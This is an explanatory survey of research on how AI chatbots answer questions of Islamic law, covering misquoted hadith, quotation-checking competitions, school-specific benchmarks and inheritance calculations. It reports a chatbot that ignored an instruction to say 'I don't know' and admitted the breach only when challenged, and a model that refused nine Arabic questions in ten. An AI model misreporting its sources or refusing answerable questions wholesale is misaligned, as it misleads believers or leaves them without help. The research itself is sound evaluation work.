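In a study in the *Journal of Digital Islamicate Research*, Wahid put 80 questions on Islamic law to five Islamic chatbots. Wahid scored the answers on clarity, reasoning, textual evidence and soundness of method, and also used Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank tasks from recalling a fact to evaluating an argument. Wahid judged accuracy by the standards of two early approaches to Islamic law, those of the Ahl al-hadith, who kept close to transmitted texts, and the Ahl al-ra'y, who gave more room to reasoned opinion. Using both standards was fairer than using one, because an answer that reasons by analogy might satisfy only the second group.

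The five chatbots differed widely in quality, but all fell short of the standards of Islamic legal reasoning. They attributed verses and hadith to the wrong sources, oversimplified the law and gave inconsistent answers. None earned the label "Trusted Educational Output", a modest standard because educational material does not have to settle anyone's case. Wahid attributes the failure to the nature of Islamic knowledge, which depends on authenticated chains of transmission. Even a clear, well-organised answer is unreliable if it credits the Prophet with words from another source.

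The verdict applies to the apps as Wahid tested them, and developers often replace the model behind an app. Ansari began in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT models, moved to Anthropic's Claude and then to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by August 2026 ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The general assistants made similar mistakes in 2025. Kadous and colleagues report that in the middle of that year ChatGPT told users that washing the knees was a preferred part of the ritual washing before prayer. No verse, hadith or school of law mentions this.

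### A library in Palermo

El Ganadi's examples come from Digital Maktaba, a project to build an AI-assisted catalogue for Arabic-script books at the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo. Most of the recorded errors date from 2023 and 2024 and involve ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of how often current models fail. They are useful as examples of the types of error the project's scholars encountered in their ordinary work.

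El Ganadi lists fabricated hadith reports, but the detailed cases concern cataloguing. ChatGPT invented categories such as "Sīrah in Persian" and "Sīrah in Azerbaijani" for biographies of the Prophet, although Islamic libraries do not divide the subject by language. It classified books on jihad mainly under warfare and neglected the term's meaning of inner spiritual struggle. In a later test, one model received a passage that named Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, three of the Prophet's closest companions, and filed it under Christians living in Muslim lands. Another answer was partly in Chinese and included an invented label for a level that does not exist in the classification.

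These mistakes can outlast a bad chat reply because other libraries copy catalogue records. A researcher who searches under the right subject won't find a book that software has filed under the wrong one.

The project also built Amin al-Maktaba, a GPT-4 chatbot with a curated library, and instructed it to answer "I don't know" when it lacked information. It often speculated anyway, and in one recorded exchange it acknowledged breaking the rule only after the user pointed this out. Such an instruction is therefore not enough by itself, at least for a model of that generation.

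In one of El Ganadi's tests, in March 2026, Gemini Pro produced images of old manuscripts, including a page in the style of a Qur'an. The opening formula, "In the name of God, the Most Gracious, the Most Merciful", was correct, but most of the text below it was meaningless letter shapes. Images from OpenAI's DALL·E in 2024 had broken script that anyone with basic Arabic could spot. The newer pages look much more like real ones, and a person who cannot read Arabic might well take one for scripture.

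### How software checks a quotation

*IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public test of such checking, a competition held in 2025. The organisers asked six language models 251 questions and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every quotation and judged whether its wording was right.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadith quoted | Correct |
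|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Gemma-2-9b, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| Jais-13B-Chat | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Llama got 3 of its 564 hadith right. The models tested were small, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and these results are now out of date. Current models know the texts much better. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) includes 4,000 multiple-choice questions on hadith from the six canonical collections, with the chains of narrators removed so that a model could not identify a collection from the names. Kadous and colleagues report that on its leaderboard in May 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0% on hadith and GPT-5 88.2%. Choosing the right option is easier than reciting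 a text, so these scores do not show how often the same models misquote.

All six models quoted Qur'anic verses more accurately than hadith. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the Qur'an being short and standardised, while the hadith collections are far larger and more varied. The difference also affects checking, which is done in steps.

A checker first has to find the quotation, marking the character where it starts and the character where it ends. Quotation marks are not a reliable guide, and the model may have garbled the text. The competition scored this step with F1, which combines two shares: how much of the text that a program marked really was quotation, and how much of the quotation it marked. The organisers averaged F1 over verses, hadith and ordinary text, so that the ordinary text, by far the largest part, would not dominate. The best team, Burhan AI, reached 90.1%, using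 a language model equipped with software tools. A program that marked nothing would have scored 36.2%. (El Ganadi gives the best score as 66.97%, but that belonged to the team in fourth place.)

The next step is to match the quotation against a trusted text. For a verse, the software typically standardizes the spelling, looks for an exact match, and then looks for near matches in letters or meaning. It must then compare the vowel marks, because a single mark can reverse the meaning. Verse 9:3 declares that God and his Messenger are free of any obligation to the idolaters. Changing one vowel makes it mean that God is free of any obligation to the idolaters and to his Messenger. The competition therefore counted a wrong vowel mark as an error.

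Hadith are harder to match than verses because the same saying may appear in several collections in different words. Stricter matching catches more altered texts but also rejects more genuine variants. Team TCE's system retrieved likely originals and had GPT-4o compare the quoted text with them, word for word for verses and more loosely for hadith. The system judged 91.2% of verses and 86.6% of hadith correctly. HUMAIN's system, which required an exact match for hadith, judged 90.2% of verses and 76.7% of hadith correctly. The two systems differed in other ways, but the gap in hadith scores suggests that exact matching is too crude for hadith.

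The checker must then correct the wrong quotation or report that no original exists. The best team, HUMAIN, succeeded 68.2% of the time. A program that declared every wrong quotation beyond repair would have scored 67.5%, because about two-thirds of the wrong quotations in the test had no genuine original to restore. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should try to prevent errors while the model is writing, for example through retrieval, instead of repairing them later.

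Removing an invented hadith can leave the ruling based on it in place, a problem the competition did not address. If a chatbot says an act is forbidden because of such a hadith, and software deletes only the hadith, the user still sees the prohibition but no reason for it. The software also needs to remove the ruling, or at least tell the user that the evidence for it was invented.

A checker can flag a quotation for a person when it is unsure. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin note in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* that every system in the 2025 competition had to give a verdict on every quotation. They collected seven model verdicts on each quotation and abstained when the verdicts disagreed too much. Agreement is imperfect evidence because seven models can share a mistake, but the method gives a scholar a shorter list to review.

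### Judging an answer without looking anything up

*Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, August 2026) describes a system for a task from the HalluScoring 2026 competition. Ziani trained Google's Gemma 4 12B to judge whole answers without consulting a library. The system reads an Arabic question and an answer written by Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a Qatari model, decides whether the answer contains an error, and then picks the correct answer from six similar options.

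Ziani trained the error detector on 43,400 questions with right or wrong answers. For 5,000 of them, he took published answers and changed one or more words in a verse or hadith, leaving the surrounding text fluent. He used another 15,100 questions to train the system to choose among options. On 600 test questions, 341 of which had faulty answers, the detector judged 93.5% of the answers correctly (an F1 of 0.928, averaged over faulty and sound answers). The system chose the right option 89.5% of the time. Its combined score, the average of 0.928 and 0.895, was 0.912. Fanar's 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.894 when it judged its own answers without special training.

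That gain is small and open to doubt. The training data include 600 questions from HalluTruthQA, which also supplied the 600 test questions, and Ziani does not say whether the two sets overlap. If they do, the system may have memorized answers instead of judging them. His scoring was also more generous than the competition's, which gave credit for choosing the right option only if the system had also judged the original answer correctly.

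The official results are safer to rely on. Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026), in *Halluscoring 2026*, tested the entries on 200 hidden questions about Islam, barring retrieval and limiting entries to 13 billion parameters. The winning team, which adapted the Saudi model ALLaM-7B, scored 88.2% when its system could see the six options before judging the answer and 85.9% when it could not. The lower figure is closer to real use, because people who consult a chatbot don't have a list of six answers that is sure to include the right one.

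Some of the errors Ziani reports show what goes wrong without a library. Fanar credited a prayer to the prophet Hud, and the detector accepted this, although verse 7:89 of the Qur'an attributes it to Shu'ayb. Both prophets warned their people, so the answer sounded right. Asked which of the Prophet's companions died last, Fanar named Anas ibn Malik. The detector correctly marked this answer as wrong but then chose the option that named Anas. Another apparent error was partly the fault of the test. Fanar cited verse 2:185 for the duty to fast and the answer key listed 2:183, but both verses support the duty.

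These detectors can also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. In a HalluScoring task that covered several subjects, the best system scored 94.1 on practice data and 77.2 on the final test, on a scale where guessing gives 50. The final test consisted of questions selected because they tended to make models hallucinate. A detector that judges by plausibility is weakest on convincing forgeries, which are the ones users most need it to catch.

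### Chatbots that search first

Ansari, which had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026, searches before it answers. The software sends the user's question to the model with four search tools, which cover the Qur'an, hadith collections, a roughly 18,000-page encyclopedia of Islamic law, and an encyclopedia of Qur'an commentary. The model requests a search, reads the results and may search again, up to ten times. Each hadith comes with its collection, number and grade, which the model can pass on to the user. The operators' published instructions allow the model to cite only hadith that the search returned and to attribute a ruling to a scholar only with a reference.

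During Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions and found no hallucinations. With so few questions, a system that hallucinated in 8% of its answers would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none. Ansari did worse on IslamicLegalBench, an outside test of 718 questions on Islamic law. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had a hallucination rate of 21.4%, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5 and 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

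Searching a trusted library therefore did not give Ansari a lower rate than general models on hard legal questions. The rule about sources can stop a model from inventing a hadith, but the model can still misreport a genuine source, as ChatGPT did with the yoga rulings. The rule is only an instruction, like the one that Amin al-Maktaba did not follow. Kadous and colleagues describe no step that compares the finished answer with the retrieved passages. They acknowledge that errors remain, including Ansari giving the previous year's dates for Ramadan.

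Fanar-Sadiq, a Qatari system accessed more than 1.9 million times in under a year, relies less on the model following instructions. Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026) write in *Fanar-Sadiq* that it sorts each question into one of nine types and sends it to a tool built for that type. If a user asks for verse 2:255, the system copies the text from a database, so the model cannot misquote it. It retrieves set prayers in the same way and uses a calculator for zakat. For legal questions, a model writes the answer from retrieved documents and tags each piece of evidence, and the system then checks the quotations.

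The step that sorts questions by type was correct for 90.1% of 700 test questions, so about one in ten could go to the wrong tool. A misrouted request for a verse may reach a model that writes the reply in its own words.

### Genuine texts, wrong rules

A chatbot can quote a text exactly and still misuse it. In English, the whole of Quran 107:4 reads "So woe to those who pray", and the next verse completes the sentence with "who are heedless of their prayer". A chatbot that quoted only the first of these verses as a warning against prayer would pass any check of its wording.

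The IslamicEval judges assessed only the wording of quotations, not whether they were relevant to the question or whether the answer was right. Verse numbers and narrators did not count either, so a genuine saying credited to the wrong companion was marked correct. Similarly, a checker without authenticity grades cannot flag weak hadith, which appear in four of the six canonical collections and match their sources as well as sound ones do.

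The 2026 edition of the competition is broader. *Call for Participation* (Magdy, 2026) lists separate labels for verses, hadith wording, chains of transmission and claimed sources, and a new task in which programs decide whether a citation is relevant to the question.

Even specialists often disagree about which passages answer a question. In another part of IslamicEval 2025, three experts at a time judged whether passages answered particular questions. Their agreement was 0.28 for the Qur'an and 0.24 for hadith, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best program that searched for the passages scored only 0.34 out of 1 for finding the right ones and ranking them first. A system that retrieves the wrong passages can mislead users even if it quotes them accurately.

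A chatbot can also cite a relevant text that doesn't support its ruling. Verse 4:43 tells believers not to approach prayer while drunk. If someone asks whether Muslims may drink, a chatbot might quote and number that verse correctly but conclude that alcohol is fine between prayers. Muslim scholars hold that verse 5:90, which forbids wine altogether, came later and is the final rule. To catch this error, a checker would have to know the order of revelation and how scholars apply it, which is part of what a mufti studies.

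## Tests of Islamic law: schools, abstention and inheritance shares

Researchers test whether language models give correct rulings by asking them questions of Islamic law and comparing the answers with legal texts or, for inheritance, with an exact calculation. Software that checks quotations cannot be used to check whether a ruling is right. The schools of law often disagree, so a fair test needs a correct answer for each school.

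### One question, four schools

The Prophet Muhammad held a funeral prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia, who had died far away. Hanafi and Maliki scholars regard this as a privilege of the Prophet, so they do not prescribe a funeral prayer when the body is elsewhere. Shafi'i and Hanbali scholars do prescribe it. A chatbot that tells every Sunni Muslim to hold the prayer is therefore wrong for Hanafis and Malikis.

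*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduced FiqhQA (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence), a test built from 120 questions about prayer, fasting, purity, alms, pilgrimage, and marriage and divorce. The rulings come from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, which sets out the positions of the Sunni schools. Each question has four answers, one per school, in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o drafted and translated the pairs, and human reviewers corrected them. The researchers asked six models to answer each question according to a named school.

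GPT-4o also marked the answers as fully correct, partly correct or wrong, including its own, since it was one of the six models. People marked a tenth of the answers as a check. They agreed with GPT-4o at 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed with each other at 0.82 and 0.69.

The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers. The columns for the schools cover the English questions.

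| Model | Hanafi | Hanbali | Shafi'i | Maliki | English average | Arabic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 49 | 41 | 37 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 42 | 36 | 34 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar 9B | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |
| ALLaM 7B | 27 | 26 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15 | 21 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 7 |

GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi law than on Maliki law. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web has more material on the Hanafi school than on any other. Their figures show nearly the same skew in Gemini, though they describe it as even across the schools. Part of the skew could come from the answer key, since the researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries. But Fanar did no better on Hanafi questions than on Hanbali or Maliki ones, which suggests that the answer key is not the main cause.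 Users cannot see the difference, but a Moroccan who follows the Maliki school gets worse answers from GPT-4o than a Turkish Hanafi does.

The models also did worse in Arabic, the language of the encyclopedia. GPT-4o mostly went from fully correct to partly correct answers, while its wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. The marking may explain some of this, since an answer could drop to "partly correct" for adding relevant material that the reference answer lacked. The marking instructions also did not account for differences in vocabulary between the schools. For example, *wajib* ("obligatory") has a special meaning in Hanafi law, while the other schools use it as a synonym for *fard*.

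Chatbot users often do not name a school, so the model has to choose one or present several. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* found Gemini and Claude more likely than other assistants to recognise legitimate disagreement among scholars. Kadous and colleagues report that Ansari, a system designed to respect all the schools, came first on the IslamicMMLU leaderboard with 94.2% overall and 87.2% on Islamic law, but that its answers leaned towards the Shafi'i school.

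### When "I don't know" is the better answer

Atif and colleagues retested the three best models on 48 of the questions in each language and told them to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt. They threatened the model with jail if it disobeyed. In a stricter version of the prompt, they added that the user would go to prison and pay a fine if the model made a mistake.

GPT-4o, the most accurate model overall, was the least willing to abstain. With the milder prompt it answered every English question and got about 45% of them wrong. With the stricter prompt it declined 38% of the Arabic questions and still got 30% wrong. Gemini, with the milder prompt, declined 90% of the Arabic questions, answered 9% correctly and got about 1% wrong. (On 48 questions, one answer is worth two percentage points, so that is one mistake at most.)

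The two results differ because giving right answers and recognising doubtful ones are separate skills, and Kalai and colleagues showed that the usual tests reward only the first. None of the three models had mastered the second. Gemini's caution was indiscriminate, since it had answered only 23% of the Arabic questions wrongly when it could not decline. Fanar declined 84% of the Arabic questions with the stricter prompt but only 4% of the English ones, and it got 54% of the English questions wrong. The questions were the same, so the language of the conversation influenced Fanar's refusals more than the difficulty of the law did. Developers who instruct a chatbot to admit ignorance should test that instruction in every language the chatbot supports.

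An invented example shows why accuracy alone is a poor way to choose an adviser. Two chatbots receive the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 |

If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and a refusal scores nothing, Model A scores 70 − 30*c* and Model B scores 50 − 10*c*. Both score 40 if *c* is 1. If *c* is 3, Model A scores −20 and Model B scores 20. Model B is the better adviser whenever a wrong answer loses more than a right one gains.

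If the two models do equally well on the 60 questions that Model B answered, then Model A got 20 of the 40 that Model B declined right and 20 wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Refusals can also do harm, for example when someone has no scholar to ask. If each refusal loses *d* points, Model B scores higher only when *c* is greater than 1 + 2*d*. If *d* is one half, the penalty for a wrong answer must be more than two points for Model B to score higher. Model B is still the better choice for a question about whether a divorce has taken effect, because a wrong answer could lead someone to remarry while still married under their own law. Model A might be fine for a question about which hand to eat with.

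On the Arabic questions, GPT-4o with the stricter prompt got roughly 32% right and 30% wrong, a net score of about 2 per hundred when *c* is 1. Gemini with the milder prompt scored higher, at 8, but refused nine questions out of ten. A user who meets that many refusals will probably go to another chatbot.

### Reasons for rules and exact conditions

FiqhQA covers little beyond worship and family matters and leaves out the Shia schools. Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, added contracts, property, crime and finance, and drew on seven schools: the four Sunni ones, the Twelver and Zaydi Shia schools, and the Zahiri school. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 books written over some 1,200 years and extracted 271 questions and answers. The team turned these into 718 test questions of 13 types at three levels:

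- Low (509 questions): recall, such as who wrote a book or whether it discusses a topic.
- Moderate (112 questions): exact content, such as the conditions that a jurist sets for a contract.
- High (97 questions): reasoning, such as the purpose of a rule, its application to new facts, or a comparison of schools.

Nine models answered from memory, without access to the books. The percentages below are for prompts that included a few solved examples. Partly correct answers make up most of the rest, and some of those also count as hallucinations.

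| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7 | 21.3 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 19.2 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| Grok-4 | 61.7 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.2 | 33.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.9 | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.8 | 31.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.7 | 59.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 57.4 | 0.8 |

OpenAI's o3 model compared every answer with the specialist's. It was supposed to flag as a hallucination every wrong answer and any partly correct answer that contained invented material. The hallucination rate in this test is therefore largely a count of wrong answers, and 21% is not the share of answers with made-up sources. Two experts in Islamic law marked 140 of the harder answers without seeing each other's marks or o3's. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, another scale where 1 is perfect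 and 0 is chance, was 0.73 for correctness and 0.72 for hallucination.

The judge does not seem to have applied its own rule consistently. GPT-5 got four of the 17 questions about legal maxims wrong, which should have produced at least four flags, but its published hallucination rate for those questions corresponds to one. Applying the rule consistently would give somewhat higher rates, at least for the reasoning questions.

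The overall scores give each of the 13 question types equal weight, so five questions that compare schools count as much as 267 questions about whether a book covers a topic. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%. That figure would overstate its ability, because the 267 questions were very easy. Even Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of them right, which suggests that the answer was nearly always yes.

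For the same reason, small differences in the table mean little. Elmahjub and colleagues report that GPT-5 gained 2.2 points when the prompt included solved examples, but two of the five school-comparison questions account for more than the whole gain. They still seem right in their wider conclusion that a few examples can show a model the format of an answer but cannot supply the contents of a book it never learned.

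GPT-5 averaged 76% on the low level, 54% on the moderate level and 65% on the high level. Its scores differed more between particular types of question. GPT-5 correctly explained the reason for a rule 78% of the time but correctly listed the conditions of a rule only 47% of the time, although listing the conditions is usually easier for a law student.

Elmahjub and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about the *Mukhtasar* of al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi manual. One was about why selling one debt for another is banned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly named the risk of usury and the uncertainty of the exchange, and explained when the sale becomes lawful. The other was about Abu Hanifa's conditions for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. The answer key lists six conditions, which are to specify the type, variety, description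 and quantity of the goods, the delivery date, and the amount paid. Claude's list included the availability of the goods and the place of delivery, which were not in the key, and the judge marked them as hallucinations.

The likely reason is that such facts are rare in the training text, which is also how Kalai and colleagues explain why chatbots invent people's birthdays. Thousands of texts discuss why Islamic law forbids usury, but a list of conditions in one manual may appear only a few times. The specialist had also chosen some books because they were less common online, which made recall harder.

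Marking also explains part of the gap. A discussion of reasons can earn full marks in many wordings, while a list loses marks for any missing or extra item. In the *salam* example, this may have penalised Claude for recalling a genuine Hanafi rule that the answer key omitted. The *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi manual, credits Abu Hanifa with seven conditions, and the seventh is naming the place of delivery when the goods are expensive to carry.

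Fifty-one of the questions contained a deliberate false assumption. One stated that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asked what happens if only three attend. The Sunni schools that require witnesses ask for two, so a model that accepts the assumption could tell a couple that their valid marriage is void. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 false assumptions, GPT-5 accepted nine and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 44. People who ask about their own lives often start from half-remembered information, so spotting false assumptions may matter more in practice than being able to name a book's author.

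### Dividing an estate

Inheritance is the easiest part of Islamic law to grade, because the Qur'an assigns fixed fractions to close relatives and the amounts must add up to the estate. Suppose a woman dies and leaves 240,000 after her debts and bequests. Her husband, mother and two full sisters survive her, her father is dead, and she has no children.

All four relatives inherit under Sunni law. The husband's share is a half, because she had no children. The two sisters share two-thirds. The mother would normally receive a third, but she receives a sixth because the dead woman had more than one sibling. Together the shares come to more than the estate:

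1/2 + 2/3 + 1/6 = 3/6 + 4/6 + 1/6 = 8/6

When inheritance shares add up to more than the whole estate, Sunni jurists reduce every share in proportion, a step called *'awl*. For example, shares of three sixths, four sixths and one sixth become three eighths, four eighths and one eighth.

| Heir | Fixed share | Share after reduction | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1/2 | 3/8 | 90,000 |
| Two sisters together | 2/3 | 4/8 | 120,000 |
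| Mother | 1/6 | 1/8 | 30,000 |

Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, use the same sum of 8/6 to explain the rule.

Twelver Shia law gives a different result. It ranks blood relatives in classes, with parents and children in the first and siblings in the second. Siblings inherit only if nobody in the first class survives, so the mother excludes the sisters. The husband still takes his half. The mother takes the other half, a third of the estate as her fixed share and the rest because no other blood relative has a claim. Each receives 120,000. Twelver jurists reject proportional reduction altogether, and this case does not need it.

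A chatbot that applied the Sunni calculation to a Twelver family would give the sisters 120,000 that Twelver law does not allow them and the mother only a quarter of her share, with no visible error in the arithmetic.

Adding up the amounts catches some errors. If a model forgets the reduction, it awards 120,000, 160,000 and 40,000, which is 80,000 more than the woman left. Other errors pass this check. If the model overlooks the rule about siblings and gives the mother a third, the shares add up to 9/6, and after reduction the husband gets 80,000, the sisters about 106,667 and the mother about 53,333. All these amounts are wrong, but they add up to 240,000.

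### How models do on inheritance

*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance in Arabic, each with six options, and scored each model by the percentage it answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from fatwas on IslamWeb, a Qatari website, and four experts reviewed them. Half were for beginners, and half were advanced, with more relatives and more complicated fractions.

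| Model | Beginner | Advanced | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8 | 61.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57.8 | 39.8 | 48.8 |
| Fanar 7B | 60.4 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| Mistral Saba 24B | 58.6 | 30.4 | 44.5 |
| ALLaM 7B | 58.0 | 27.8 | 42.9 |

The two top-scoring models are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model not trained to do this, fell far behind on the advanced questions. Working step by step seems to matter more than model size for inheritance questions.

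The weaker models made mistakes at every stage. Fanar denied a mother her one-sixth share because the dead man had a son, although the Qur'an gives it to her in that case. ALLaM gave a share to a father who was not in the question and calculated an eighth of 24,000 as 6,000. Llama supported one answer with a Qur'anic verse that does not exist.

The strongest models had trouble with the schools of Islamic law. When asked for the Maliki position on an intersex heir whose sex is uncertain, Gemini gave the Shafi'i reasoning instead. On disputed points, all the models examined followed the majority opinion and did not mention valid minority views.

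Some correct answers also rested on bad reasoning. The researchers read the explanations behind 40 correct answers and found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of Llama's. Gemini's explanations were sound. Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how well a weak model can help a family, because a family's question would not come with six possible answers.

The questions were part of QIAS 2025, a competition on Islamic inheritance and Islamic knowledge. It drew 44 teams in the development phase and 18 in the final test (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025, *QIAS 2025*). *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) chose each answer by a vote among three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. This method scored up to 92.7% and took third place. Voting corrects a mistake only when the models don't share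 it, so it offers little protection if all three favour the majority legal view.

### Marking every step

The MAWARITH benchmark of Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues removes the options. It has 12,500 Arabic cases, 500 of them for testing. An inheritance calculator produced the correct shares, and specialists added explanations. A model has to name the heirs, work out who excludes whom, assign the shares, decide whether the shares need adjusting, and divide the estate. Besides *'awl*, the possible adjustment is *radd*, which returns a surplus to the heirs when the fixed shares add up to less than the whole. The score is a weighted average of four parts:

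MIR-E = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final division

The part for adjustment counts only if the model got the heirs and shares entirely right.

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901. The best open model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.437, and the other four scored between 0.328 and 0.391. Gemini's score is higher than the share of cases it got fully right. It named exactly the right heirs in 390 of the 500 cases, also gave the right shares in 373 of them, and also chose the right adjustment in 372, so at least a quarter of its solutions had a flaw. A few of these flaws may be harmless, because the scoring could penalise a model for using a synonym for a relative.

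The scoring is lenient about amounts. Bouchekif and colleagues count a share, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1, as correct if it is within 0.1 of the right one. A model could therefore give the mother an eighth instead of her fixed share of a sixth without losing marks, though the difference is 10,000 in an estate of 240,000.

Most of the errors concerned who inherits. The five models in the error count included a relative with no right to inherit 2,405 times and excluded one who had that right 1,232 times. Llama, for instance, sometimes gave shares to brothers and uncles even though a living son excludes both. Some errors were linguistic. Several models read the Arabic for "four daughters of a son's son" as two different kinds of heir.

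One error involved the rule about siblings in the example above. In a test case, a man left both parents and four half-sisters on his mother's side. The father excludes the half-sisters, but they still reduce the mother's share to a sixth. A model gave her a third and quoted verse 4:11 of the Qur'an in support. The quotation was genuine but left out the next clause, which sets her share at a sixth if the dead person has siblings.

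Models that identified the heirs and shares correctly usually got the remaining steps right. Gemini made one mistake in 373 cases when deciding on the adjustment, so arithmetic is a small part of the problem for a strong model.

### A small model with a rule book

The 2026 QIAS competition used the MAWARITH cases and the same kind of score. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 teams took part. Those that published a paper scored between 0.742 and 0.935.

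Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues won with the system described in *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026). They wrote a program that solves inheritance cases by fixed rules and used it to produce about 100,000 solved examples. For each new question, their system retrieved the most similar examples and gave them to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which wrote the solution. Software then checked that the solution was complete and that the shares added up to about 100%. Without this help, the same model had scored 0.347 on a practice set, though that set contained many more surplus cases than the final test.

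Relatives who exclude one another over several generations accounted for 42% of the remaining errors, fractions for 31%, *'awl* for 18% and badly formatted answers for 9%. Swaileh and colleagues also found that passages from selected legal books matched the questions much better than passages from the web.

The winners already had a program that could solve the cases, so they could have run it directly on the questions. The second-place team did something similar. It used a language model only to read the Arabic and list the relatives, and a rule-based program to work out the exclusions, shares and final amounts. It scored 0.931, almost the same as the winner.

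The second design is better for real families. A specialist can read the rules in the program, correct them, and add a separate set for each school, so a Twelver family would get Twelver rules once someone had written them. The language model can still get the family relationships wrong, but the system can show the user its list of relatives to confirm. Most people can check that list, but not a calculation with eighths and twenty-fourths.

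### What newer models have overtaken

The gap between commercial and open models in MAWARITH closed within months, at least for teams that adapted the models. The winners used a small open model, and another with only four billion parameters scored 0.907 after a team trained it first on fatwas and then on inheritance cases, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.901. The poor results of open models in the 2025 test are therefore an outdated guide to what such models can do with training, although a general open model used without further training may still fail.

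Newer models do not always score higher. In 2026, one team got 0.84 from GPT-5.4 Thinking with prompts alone, less than Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored with a different prompt. Differences in the instructions and required output format can affect the score more than using a newer model does.

FiqhQA's top score of 46% is also old, since it comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Ansari scored much higher on the Islamic law questions in IslamicMMLU, at 87.2%, but the two scores are not comparable. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) lists FiqhQA as a test of open-ended rulings and IslamicMMLU as multiple choice. On IslamicLegalBench, Ansari's newer model and library did not improve on GPT-5's hallucination rate.

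The inheritance tests MAWARITH and QIAS 2026 both follow the majority opinion, so a correct Twelver answer to the example of the two sisters would count as wrong. They also leave out cases with an unborn child, a missing relative, several deaths in succession or an heir of uncertain sex, which the organisers plan to add. The MIR-E score gives a model no credit for asking questions, though a mufti would ask whether a missing brother is alive or a widow is pregnant before dividing the estate, and might hold back part of it until he had an answer.

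## How fatwa authorities have responded in Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia

Fatwa authorities have responded to chatbots in two main ways. Some tell believers not to take rulings from AI. Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, has said this, as did a meeting of fatwa boards hosted by Turkey's state religious directorate, Diyanet, in November 2026. Others build their own chatbots and attach a warning. Muhammadiyah, one of Indonesia's two largest Muslim organisations, introduced ChatHPT in November 2026 with a notice that its answers are not official fatwas.

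### Egypt: why an AI answer is not a fatwa

In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, Dar al-Ifta replies to a user who often asked AI applications about Islamic law and wanted to know whether this was allowed. It first rules that AI is lawful in principle, citing a Qur'anic verse that describes everything in the heavens and on earth as being of service to people (45:13) and a hadith that whatever God has not mentioned is pardoned. The ruling on any particular use depends on its purpose, and can be anything from obligatory to forbidden.

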